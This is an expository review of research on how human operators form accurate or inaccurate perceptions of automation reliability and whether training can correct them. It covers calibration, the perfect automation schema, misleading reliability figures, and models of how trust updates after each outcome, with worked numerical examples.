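# How operators form accurate perceptions of automation, and whether training can change them

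## What an accurate perception of automation is, and the two questions left open

Automation is any system that carries out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Examples include an autopilot, the controller that regulates a pump in a pasteurisation plant, the alert that warns an air traffic controller about two converging aircraft, and an AI program that suggests a diagnosis. New technology is not necessarily automation. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the example of a sharper radar display, which is not automation if the air traffic controller's tasks stay the same.

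Few such systems are right every time. An operator is anyone who supervises the automation, uses it or takes its advice. Operators therefore act on a belief about how good the automation is, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in automation* (2004), opens with an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

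Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these errors their standard names. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. When the dangerous condition is rare, even a sensitive alarm is usually false when it sounds, and designers often ignore that rarity when they set the threshold. Parasuraman and Riley also blamed designers and managers who automate a function without considering the people who will work with it. Automating this way can lead operators to misuse or disuse the system regardless of what they believe about it.

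Complacency is a kind of misuse in which an operator checks the automation less often than its actual reliability warrants. In the best-known experiment on complacency, participants missed faults in a highly reliable system. But Kelly and colleagues report an objection from the engineering psychologist Neville Moray that even a person who checks such a system at the best possible rate will miss some faults. An experimenter therefore cannot demonstrate complacency by counting missed faults, and has to show that the operator checked too seldom.

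### From belief to reliance and back

Perceived reliability is the operator's estimate of how often the automation will be right. A mental model is a fuller, working understanding of what the automation does, when and why. An operator can have one without the other. For example, a controller may know that a conflict alert is sometimes wrong but not know which traffic patterns set it off.

Lee and See sort the information behind such beliefs into performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one kind of information from another. For example, someone who knows what a system is for can guess, perhaps wrongly, how well it will perform before seeing it run.

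Trust is the attitude that the automation will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation where one could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or accepting the suggested diagnosis. Lee and See take this distinction from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. If trust meant reliance, an operator who trusts an autopilot and still flies by hand would seem to distrust it. She may fly by hand because she has no time to engage the autopilot, because setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or because she thinks she flies better.

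An operator's trust also depends on more than reasoning from her beliefs about the system. Lee and See describe three routes to trust. In the analytic route, the operator weighs evidence. In the analogical route, she judges the system by the category it seems to belong to or by what colleagues say about it. In the affective route, she goes by feeling. In their account, feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. If so, an operator could learn the system's correct error rate and still trust it as much as before.

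Reliance then determines what the operator sees next. A person who has switched a pump to manual control cannot watch the automatic controller work, so she gets no evidence that might change her mind. But if a system highlights possible targets on a screen, an operator can ignore the highlights and still see whether they were right. People also monitor a system less when they trust it strongly, and can miss its occasional faults. Lee and See use this loop to explain the large differences between individuals. A slightly more trusting operator engages the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier one never engages it.

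### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely trust or perceived reliability matches the automation's actual capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely the operator's trust distinguishes situations where the automation does well from those where it does badly. Lee and See describe resolution as poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

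Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time in fog, with half the cases in each, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. An operator who estimates 80% in both conditions has the average exactly right but has zero resolution, since she underrates the aid by 15 points in clear weather and overrates it by 15 in fog.

What this costs depends on what she can do alone. Say she is right 75% of the time in either weather, knows it, and on each case either takes the aid's answer or uses her own. Believing 80%, she always follows the aid and is right 80% of the time. If she followed it only in clear weather, she would be right in 95% of the clear cases and 75% of the foggy ones, which averages 85%. Other beliefs give other results:

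| Belief about the aid in clear weather | Belief about the aid in fog | What the operator does | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Always follows it | 80% |
| 95% | 65% | Follows it in clear weather only | 85% |
| 80% | 50% | Follows it in clear weather only | 85% |
| 85% | 78% | Always follows it | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | Never follows it | 75% |

The operator who estimates the aid's accuracy at 80% and 50% underrates it by 15 points in both conditions, but her performance doesn't suffer. The operator who estimates 85% and 78% distinguishes between the conditions, but the difference is too small to change what she does. Performance depends on whether each estimate falls on the correct side of the operator's own accuracy.

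Whether the operator follows the aid therefore also depends on how accurate she thinks she is. If she believes the aid is right 80% of the time, and wrongly believes that she is right 85% of the time, she will never follow it. Kelly and colleagues describe a framework by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people compare the perceived reliability of the aid with that of doing the task by hand. Fog may also reduce the operator's own accuracy. If she is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, and knows this, she should follow the aid in both conditions and would then score 80%. If she instead believes that the aid is right 80% of the time in both conditions, she will reject it in clear weather and score 77.5%, so the same mistaken belief that led to misuse in the earlier example leads to disuse here.

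Lee and See also use the term "temporal specificity" for how quickly trust follows when a change in the situation alters the automation's capability. An operator may know that fog degrades the aid and still be slow to adjust their trust when fog comes in.

An accurate perception is therefore not the same as a favourable one. In their guidelines for designers of air traffic systems, Kelly and colleagues wrote that training should bring controllers to an appropriate level of trust, neither too much nor too little, and added: "There are cases where training should make the controller not trust the system." Fog in the example is such a case. They illustrate well-judged trust with the Short-Term Conflict Alert, which went into operational service in the UK in 1996. Controllers came to accept and rely on it even though it gives nuisance alerts, warnings that are technically correct but useless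 because the controller has already acted. Kelly and colleagues attribute this trust to controllers knowing the system's limits and seeing its benefit.

### How operators come to hold accurate beliefs

Since researchers began to study trust in automation, they have not settled how operators form accurate beliefs about it or whether anything, training in particular, can correct inaccurate beliefs once they have formed.

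Kelly and colleagues trace the empirical work to Muir's doctoral studies at Toronto, with publications in 1987 and 1994. Lee and See cite Muir's 1987 paper for the idea of calibration. Muir also argued that trust in a machine develops through the stages psychologists had proposed for close relationships, from predictability to dependability to faith. This theory describes how trust deepens but leaves open how it comes to match the machine's capability, since an operator could pass through every stage and end up trusting too much.

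The order did not hold up either. In experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, faith mattered early and predictability late. Lee and See explain the reversal by noting that the operators began with a written description of the automation's purpose but no experience of its performance. They concluded that trust develops in no fixed sequence and depends on the information available. That seems a better account, but it leaves open which information, in what form, leads operators to the right belief. Lee and See wrote that little research had addressed how to promote appropriate trust in automation whose capability varies with circumstances, which is the hardest case and includes the fog example.

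A decade later Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, gathered 127 studies from 101 papers published between 2002 and mid-2013 and arranged the findings in three layers. Dispositional trust comes from the person; Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, give age and culture as examples of what shapes it. Situational trust depends on the context and the task. Learned trust comes from experience, and accurate beliefs about a particular system presumably form mostly in this layer. To be included in the review, a study had to be an experiment in which people used an automated system to pursue a goal, and it had to measure the relationship between trust, or a trust-related behaviour, and some other variable. It did not have to compare trust with what the system could do. Hoff and Bashir's model organises the factors that raise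 and lower trust but does not explain what makes trust accurate.

Another gap is how trust changes over time. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues observed in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that research had mostly treated trust as a steady state. A single measurement at the end of a session cannot distinguish an operator who is still learning from one who has settled on an inaccurate perception of the automation.

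### Whether training can change them

Masalonis and Parasuraman wrote in 1999 that trust tends to resist change, and they called for research on training. If they were right, this resistance would help operators keep an accurate belief through a run of bad luck, but it would also make a false belief harder to correct through instruction. They left open whether training can overcome the resistance.

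The 2003 EUROCONTROL guidelines make the more specific claim that distrust resists change more than trust does. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to "experimental evidence". In a companion volume of principles under the same main title, Kelly (2003) repeats the claim more strongly, saying the evidence shows it "conclusively". Neither guideline cites a study for it, and some findings in the review fit it poorly. In one simulated plant, fault-free running restored trust after a fault. In a statistical model of operators in another simulated plant, only the one or two most recent experiences affected trust. The review also presents as typical a controller's remark that a tool would never be trustworthy again if it failed, which supports the claim. But the remark comes from interviews with four controllers about proposed systems, so the controller was predicting how they would react.

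The guidelines on training are sensible but mostly untested. Kelly and colleagues advise that controllers learn what a tool is for and when it is likely to err, and that instructors test this understanding instead of assuming it after a few days' course. They could cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which university students did better at a combat identification task after learning when an aid was likely to fail, but they had little evidence from air traffic control. Most of the research they found used simulated industrial processes and concentrated on faults. Kelly acknowledges that the companion principles owe more to practical experience, including visits to control centres in Rome, Malmö and Stockholm, than to academic study. EUROCONTROL had therefore set a clear aim for training but had no trial showing that a course for controllers achieved it.

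Lee and See also gave tentative advice on training, chiefly to teach operators the automation's expected reliability, how it works and what it is for. They cited a study by Masalonis in which training made trust in air traffic decision aids more appropriate. They did not settle how far training can go when the automation is hard to understand. The most capable system may use algorithms that few operators can follow, and a simpler, less capable one might then serve better because people would know when to rely on it. They wrote that further investigation was needed to find out whether training could remove the need to sacrifice capability in this way. Hoff and Bashir presented their three layers as a guide for developing training interventions, work that still had to be done in 2015.

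Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, extend Lee and See's model to newer systems that work alongside people as assistants or colleagues. They call Lee and See's paper the most cited on the subject, but point out that Lee and See had in mind mechanical automation with limited intelligence and no social behaviour. They keep the model's definition of calibration as the accuracy of a judgement of trust.

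That definition sets a stricter test for training than many measures of trust do. If a course of warnings about the aid's errors persuaded the operator who believes it is right 80% of the time in all weathers to lower her estimate to 70%, a questionnaire would show that her perception had changed. But she would now stop using the aid, and her score would fall from 80% to 75%.

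## What operators believe before they use the system

An operator usually has some idea of how well a system works before she first uses it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, trace a new driver's first mental model to her own traits, the media and the people she talks to. Many drivers also read the manual. Walker and colleagues call the trust based on this model "initial learned trust". On her first drive, the driver has only this trust to rely on, so it affects whether she switches the system on and in what conditions.

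### Sources of a starting belief

Dispositional trust is the trust an operator brings to any machine. According to Walker and colleagues, it varies with age, gender, culture and personality. None of these carries information about the particular system, so dispositional trust can make an operator's estimate right only by luck. Someone inclined to trust machines will judge a good system more accurately than a bad one.

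A system's reputation carries some information, but it can mislead. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) studied operators whose automated aid was labeled a "novice" or an "expert". Operators with the "novice" aid seem to have reacted more strongly when it missed a target they could easily see themselves, and this probably made their trust match the aid's reliability less closely.

Product names have a similar effect. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, surveyed more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them the name of each system but not the brand of car. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other four names. Autopilot required the driver's hands on the wheel, so these drivers overestimated it. Super Cruise, one of the other four,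 did allow hands-free driving on some roads, and most drivers asked about it underestimated it. The survey can't fully separate the effect of a name from that of the system's reputation, because many drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot in the news.

People also carry beliefs over from one system to another that seems related. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had participants use a simulated smart home with several automated components, which spoke either with one shared voice or with four different ones. As one component became less reliable, participants' trust in all the components changed when the voice was shared, but they lost trust only in that component when the voices were different. Participants seem to have treated a shared voice as evidence that the components would fail together, though it is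 poor evidence of that. People may therefore initially judge a new product by the record of a familiar one that sounds like it. The number of voices affected participants' trust but not how they used the system.

### The perfect automation schema

Lucas and colleagues write that people commonly assume a machine is perfect when they have no experience of it and no data about it. Their example is ChatGPT users who trusted its output before learning that it could invent references. They suggest that people may have trusted it so quickly because they stood to gain so much from it. That motive is plausible, but the example doesn't show how reliable those users thought ChatGPT was.

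Psychologists call this assumption the perfect automation schema, a schema being a ready-made set of expectations about a kind of thing. The idea comes from Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from either an automated aid or another person. The students favoured the automated aids in questionnaires, but in their actual choices they were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one. Their general bias towards relying on themselves can't explain the difference, because it would count against human help too.

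Dzindolet and colleagues assumed that people expect a machine to be almost perfect. People would then see an error by a person as unremarkable but take an error by a machine as a sign that something is wrong with it. This would explain why they trust a machine highly at first and why their trust falls steeply after it makes an error.

This was an inference from a puzzling result, because nobody had yet measured the schema. Later writers have sometimes stated the idea more strongly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a scale for a related trait, says the schema's originators observed that people who held it more strongly lost more trust after errors. But the first questionnaire for measuring how strongly a person holds the schema did not appear until 2015.

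*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced that questionnaire, which later papers usually cite under the name of co-author Merritt. One of the questionnaire's two scales, high expectations, measures how well a person thinks automation performs. The other, all-or-none thinking, measures the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust.

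The two scales were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people with high expectations did not. Huber and colleagues concluded that high expectations and all-or-none thinking were probably separate, and that all-or-none thinking was closer to what the schema was supposed to be.

This changes the original explanation quite a lot, because operators with the same expectations can differ in what they take an error to mean. Suppose two operators both expect an aid to be right 95% of the time. One thinks of the other 5% as normal, so she has no reason to lower her estimate much when she sees an error. The other thinks a machine that makes errors is broken, so she stops trusting it after a single error. All-or-none thinking also makes some accurate beliefs hard to hold. An operator who sorts machines into those that work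 and those that don't has no category for an aid that is right 80% of the time.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. The 2015 questionnaire had shown poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions meant to measure the same thing did not agree well. Such noise tends to hide real relationships, so high expectations may matter more than the 2015 results suggest. Gibson and colleagues wrote a more consistent questionnaire, but it was about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they would endorse its use.

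Findings from other studies differ on which scale is related to trust. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people's confidence in a robot's threat assessments, the two most robust predictors of lower trust were all-or-none thinking and a negative attitude to interacting with robots. But in three further studies, including one of F-16 pilots and the system that automatically keeps their aircraft from hitting the ground, people with higher expectations reported more trust, and all-or-none thinking had no such positive relationship with trust. These results may differ because high expectations raise trust in general, while all-or-none thinking lowers it mostly when people see or anticipate errors. However, all of these results are correlations between questionnaire answers, and the researchers didn't change anyone's schema to test its effect on trust.

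### People who start out averse to automated advice

Not everyone begins with an inflated view of machines. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, ran an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that the advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and ranked their reliability in the same order. Trust fell after the errors and recovered afterwards, and participants forgave all three advisers equally.

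Participants didn't rate the AI above a human expert at the start or punish it more for its errors, so this result supports neither part of the original schema. Three other experiments, on loan decisions, X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant, had similar results. In the X-ray task, average trust ratings were about 83 for a human adviser, 66 for an AI and 70 for a conventional decision support system.

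The conflict with earlier findings probably arises partly because the experiments compared automation with different kinds of people. In the older experiments, the human adviser was not an expert. Someone can consistently trust a machine more than a fellow student and less than a radiologist, but an experimenter would report a bias toward automation if the adviser was the student and a bias against it if the adviser was the radiologist. Neither result shows whether people's beliefs are accurate.

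Participants in the three experiments also underestimated how reliable the support was. In the X-ray task they put its reliability at 77% on average, although it was right either 90% or 100% of the time. Participants in the loan task who had seen only correct recommendations still put it at 86%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can rate a perfect adviser above 100%, so every mistaken estimate lowers the average. Even so, the low estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that people expect perfection until they see an error.

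Earlier work also found people refusing automated help that would have served them better. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each answer, they saw the answer of an automated detector. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among those who knew that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

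The students' apparent aversion to automation may not have been there at the start. By the time they chose, they had watched the detector make errors on many trials, so they may have begun with high expectations and lost them, as the perfect automation schema would predict. Choosing themselves also cost them little. If a student was right 80% of the time and the detector 90%, she gave up one coupon in ten, or 50 cents. Some students may have believed the figures and still preferred to be paid for their own work. When asked to justify their choice, 23% of the participants in one of the experiments wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

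In another experiment with the same kind of task, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They made errors on 27% of the photographs where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues read as more misuse than disuse. This happened whether the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. So students from much the same background relied on a detector too much when its answer came first and too little when they had to choose between its record and their own, and a general dislike of machines can't explain both results.

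Aversion may also depend on how much of the decision the machine takes over. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares (2023) found that people trusted fully automated decisions about hiring and bonus payments less than human ones, but trusted a combination of human and automated support about as much as human support alone. People's objections to machines deciding about them also seem to vary. In the loan experiment, participants who imagined being the applicant were more willing to be assessed by a machine than by a human, although they had trusted the human more as an adviser. An operator who takes advice keeps the final decision, so findings about fully automated decisions may have little relevance to her.

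### Telling people a reliability figure

The simplest way to replace these guesses is to tell operators how reliable the system is. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection, cites earlier research in which uninformed operators formed unrealistic expectations. Operators who knew the system's reliability trusted and relied on it more appropriately in that research. In a 2016 study by Walliser and colleagues, participants worked with four drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew how often the labels were correct tended to use a better strategy and performed better.

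But a stated figure may be wrong. A manufacturer may have tested the system in easier conditions than the operator will meet, or a colleague may pass on a number from an older version. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, tested how wrong figures affect operators. Participants did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was right 75% of the time. One group heard beforehand that it was right 60% of the time, another 75%, and another 90%. The first experiment ran for two days and the second for four.

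At the start, each group expected roughly what it had heard. After the first day, the group that had heard 90% gave estimates that did not differ reliably from the true 75%. The group that had heard 60% still underestimated the automation at the end of both experiments. The groups differed little in how they used the automation, and their use mostly stayed the same or increased as they gained experience.

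Even an operator who weighed the evidence correctly would show part of this asymmetry. Suppose an operator sees 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. That record is about 10,000 times more probable if the true reliability is 75% than if it is 90%, but only about 150 times more probable than if it is 60%. Each error is strong evidence against 90% reliability, because such a system should make so few, while each correct answer is only slight evidence against 60%. Operators should therefore abandon an inflated figure faster than a low one. But a ratio of 150 to 1 is still overwhelming evidence, so a careful operator would have given up the low figure too.

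The low estimate must therefore have persisted for another reason. Lack of exposure is unlikely to be the reason, because the groups used the automation to a similar extent. People may tend to rate imperfect automation too low. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that decision-makers often do so, and suggests the perfect automation schema as a reason, since an error matters more to someone who expected none. This tendency would bring an inflated estimate closer to the true value and keep a deflated one below it. If so, the people who had heard 90% became accurate partly by luck.

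### Which wrong beliefs fade

Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave their participants good conditions for learning. The false belief was about a single figure, the automation's average reliability. The automation was wrong one time in four, and participants used it over several days. People seem to correct an overestimate in those conditions, but they are much less likely to do so when failures are rare. Suppose a driver has heard that a feature fails once in 1,000 uses, when it really fails once in 100. The chance that she meets no failure in her first 100 uses is more than one in three, and if she meets none, her experience will seem to confirm what she heard.

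Operators can also keep a mistaken belief about particular conditions as long as they don't encounter those conditions. Drivers who think that "Autopilot" means hands-free driving may make a hundred uneventful motorway trips without learning otherwise. Operators can lose a correct belief through the same lack of experience. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, but limitations from the manual that they did not encounter on the road dropped out of their mental models.

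## How experience changes perceived reliability

Operators have the best chance of correcting a mistaken belief about how reliable automation is when they learn after every decision whether the automation was right. They often don't get this feedback at work, but experimenters can provide it and track how the belief changes from one decision to the next.

### Failures move trust more than successes

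John Lee and Neville Moray published an early experiment of this kind in 1992, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump responded inaccurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

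Lee and Moray then fitted an equation in which trust on one trial depended on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Because each rating carries over into the next, a single fault can depress trust for some time. In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee reports that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. In a second experiment with the plant, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the automatic controllers.

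Two faults in 50 trials is a low rate, and people may react strongly to failures only because they are rare. Yang and her co-authors tested this with an aid that failed more often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 trials, picking which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

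| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures still changed trust more than successes did, even in the group whose aid was wrong on 12 of 40 trials. Participants who began with the right picture and then received bad advice lost less trust if they ignored the advice than if they followed it. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, judging a decision by its result, because the aid had made the same error in both cases.

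They also found that correct advice raised trust more when the participant had first chosen wrongly. They attribute this to a contrast effect, another bias. But the reaction could be reasonable, because the pictures a participant got wrong were probably harder on average, and being right about a hard picture may be better evidence of an aid's ability than being right about an easy one.

The larger effect of failures is not necessarily a bias either. Suppose an operator's trust stands at 75 out of 100, and she moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 100 after each success and the same fraction of the way towards 0 after each failure. Because she is 75 points from 0 and only 25 from 100, a failure lowers her trust three times as much as a success raises it. In the table, failures had about 2.6 times the effect of successes when the participant was wrong throughout, and about 3.1 times when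 she was right throughout. Average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, so these ratios are roughly what we would expect if people learned equally from successes and failures. The comparison is loose, because a trust rating is not a probability. Still, the larger effect of failures is not enough to show that people overreact to them.

### Rules for updating an estimate

To judge how well people learn, researchers need rules that turn a series of the automation's right and wrong answers into an estimate of its reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several such rules. In the formulas below, r(t) is the operator's estimate after decision t, and the outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong.

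The first is a Bayesian rule for an operator who assumes that the automation's reliability never changes:

r = (p + number right) / (p + q + number right + number wrong)

An operator's starting belief is a Beta(p, q) distribution, where p and q work like counts of right and wrong answers she had already seen before she began. Starting at Beta(8, 2) gives her an estimated reliability of 8/10, or 0.80. Every experience has equal weight, so the order of successes and failures makes no difference. Each new experience changes the estimate less as the record grows. One error lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.727 for an operator who starts at Beta(8, 2), but only to 0.792 for one who starts at Beta(80, 20).

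The delta rule instead moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome:

r(t) = r(t−1) + a(outcome − r(t−1))

The fraction a is the learning rate. An operator who follows this rule gives the latest outcome a weight of a, the one before it a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. The weight of an outcome halves about every 23 decisions at a learning rate of 0.03, and in fewer than two at 0.35.

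No single rate suits every situation. Suppose an operator's estimate has settled at 0.90 when the automation's reliability drops to 0.50. At a rate of 0.03, her estimate will still average about 0.62 after 40 decisions. A rate of 0.35 would bring her close to 0.50 within ten decisions, but her estimate would keep fluctuating. If errors occur at random, the long-run variance of the estimate is a/(2 − a) × R(1 − R), where a is the rate and R is the true reliability. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points at the slow rate and 18 at the fast one.

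The Bayesian rule and the delta rule also differ on whether the timing of a failure matters. Under the Bayesian rule, an early failure lowers the operator's estimate of reliability more, because the operator has less experience to weigh against it. Under the delta rule, a failure lowers the estimate by the same proportion whenever it occurs. *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment on risk and automation failures, found that participants lost about 31% of their trust after a failure early in a drive and about 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. This fits the delta rule better, although the experiment measured trust, not perceived reliability.

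A two-speed delta rule is one way to keep an operator's estimate of reliability steady while still letting it adapt quickly to change. The operator keeps two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign that something has changed and reports the fast one. Strickland and his co-authors call this a "two-kernel" delta rule.

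The last main candidate comes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues, who summed it up as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The operator keeps her estimate until it fits the recent record too poorly. She then weighs the evidence that the reliability has changed. If the evidence is strong, she marks a change point and bases her new estimate only on what has happened since. If it is weak, she considers whether her previous change point was a mistake and may remove it. Her estimates therefore stay flat for long stretches and then jump.

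Strickland and colleagues also tested three rules based on memory:

- The operator recalls a single past experience, usually a recent one, and answers from that.
- She answers either from the latest experience or from the average of all of them.
- She recalls earlier occasions when the automation had just produced the same short run of right and wrong answers, and expects what followed then to follow again.

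For comparison, they included a person who never changes her estimate at all.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator believes that an aid is right 80% of the time. She follows the two-speed rule with a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30. When the aid makes an error, her slow estimate falls to 0.80 − 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.776, and her fast estimate falls to 0.80 − 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.52. The gap between them is 0.256, below the threshold, so she reports the slow estimate, 0.776.

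The aid then makes a second error. The slow estimate falls to 0.753 and the fast one to 0.338. The gap is now 0.415, so she switches to reporting the fast estimate. The table continues the example through two correct answers and compares her with a Bayesian operator who started from a Beta(8, 2) prior.

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | What the two-speed operator reports | What the Bayesian operator reports |
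|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Error | 0.776 | 0.520 | 0.776 | 0.727 |
| Error | 0.753 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.667 |
| Correct | 0.760 | 0.570 | 0.760 | 0.692 |
| Correct | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.714 |

The two-speed operator loses most of her confidence in the aid after the second error and regains nearly all of it after one correct answer. Suppose both operators are right 75% of the time on their own, know this, and follow the aid only when they think it is more accurate than they are. The two-speed operator rejects the aid's advice only once, right after the second error. The Bayesian operator starts rejecting it after the first error and is still rejecting it at the end.

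Which operator does better depends on why the errors happened. If the aid is still right 80% of the time and the errors were bad luck, the two-speed operator loses little by briefly rejecting it, while the Bayesian operator gives up useful advice for longer. Such bad luck is common, because an aid this reliable will get any two given decisions wrong one time in 25. But if the aid's reliability has fallen to 40%, one lucky answer is enough to make the two-speed operator trust it again.

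An operator who follows Gallistel's rule might not change her estimate of the aid's reliability after two errors. Or she might decide that the reliability changed just before them, and count only those two outcomes. In that case, if she treated high and low reliability as equally likely after a change (p = q = 1), her estimate would drop from 0.80 to 0.25.

### The ship-classification experiments

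Strickland and colleagues compared these rules using data from three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues. *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice* (2023) reports one of the experiments, and *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) reports the other two. The participants were undergraduates at the University of Western Australia who used a set of classification rules to sort ships on a display into six types.

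For each decision, the student classified a ship and rated her confidence. She then saw the automation's classification and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer with her own answer and the automation's, and she used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. Earlier researchers had mostly asked for such estimates after a block of many decisions, which hides the effect of any single outcome.

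The automation's reliability changed during the session in seven of the eight conditions, and nobody warned the students. Only the students in the third experiment received a reliability figure at the start, when the experimenters told them the automation had been right 90% of the time in the past.

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The latest outcome strongly affected the next estimate. Students who experienced a period of low reliability also gave lower estimates when reliability was high again. The size of single adjustments does not capture this lasting effect. Students were more likely to accept the automation's advice when they thought it more reliable than their own classification. But after a period of low reliability, their acceptance of advice and their estimates diverged, so an experimenter could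 not infer one from the other.

Immediate feedback does not always make perceptions track reliability even this well. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their own performance while the reliability of their aid changed from block to block. They scored higher when the aid was more reliable, but their trust did not track its reliability and fell in both groups. Feedback on their own performance may have made the aid harder to judge. They also rated their trust, whereas the students classifying ships predicted the aid's next answer.

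### Which rule fits best

Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 of the 260 students because they seemed not to be engaging with the reliability question, and fitted every rule separately to each of the other 240. They scored each rule on how closely it matched a student's estimates, with a penalty for every extra adjustable number so that more complicated rules didn't have an unfair advantage.

The two-speed rule performed best in seven of the eight conditions when results were summed over the students in each. In the eighth, the rule of recalling a single recent experience did better, but this depended heavily on one student who answered unusually. When Strickland and colleagues excluded that student, the two-speed rule performed best there too.

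The ordinary delta rule did fairly well but could not match two features of the estimates at once. The students' estimates reacted strongly to the latest outcome, which requires a high learning rate, but also followed the automation's reliability slowly over many decisions, which requires a low one. The static Bayesian rule did poorly because it gives the latest outcome no special weight. For the two-speed rule, the slow rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 depending on the condition, and the fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44. The rates and threshold in the worked example match the averages in the condition that began at 95% reliability and then switched back and forth.

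Individual students differed a lot. For 83% of them, one of four rules fitted clearly better than the others, and the table shows the share of these students that each rule fitted best. Each condition had only about 25 of these students, so a difference of four percentage points is one student.

| Condition | Automation's true reliability | Two-speed delta rule | Ordinary delta rule | Revise only when broken | No learning |
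|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 | 42% | 15% | 9% | 21% |
| Experiment 1, low | 60% for 40, then 75% for 80 | 37% | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| Experiment 2, start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 each | 37% | 11% | 37% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 each | 22% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
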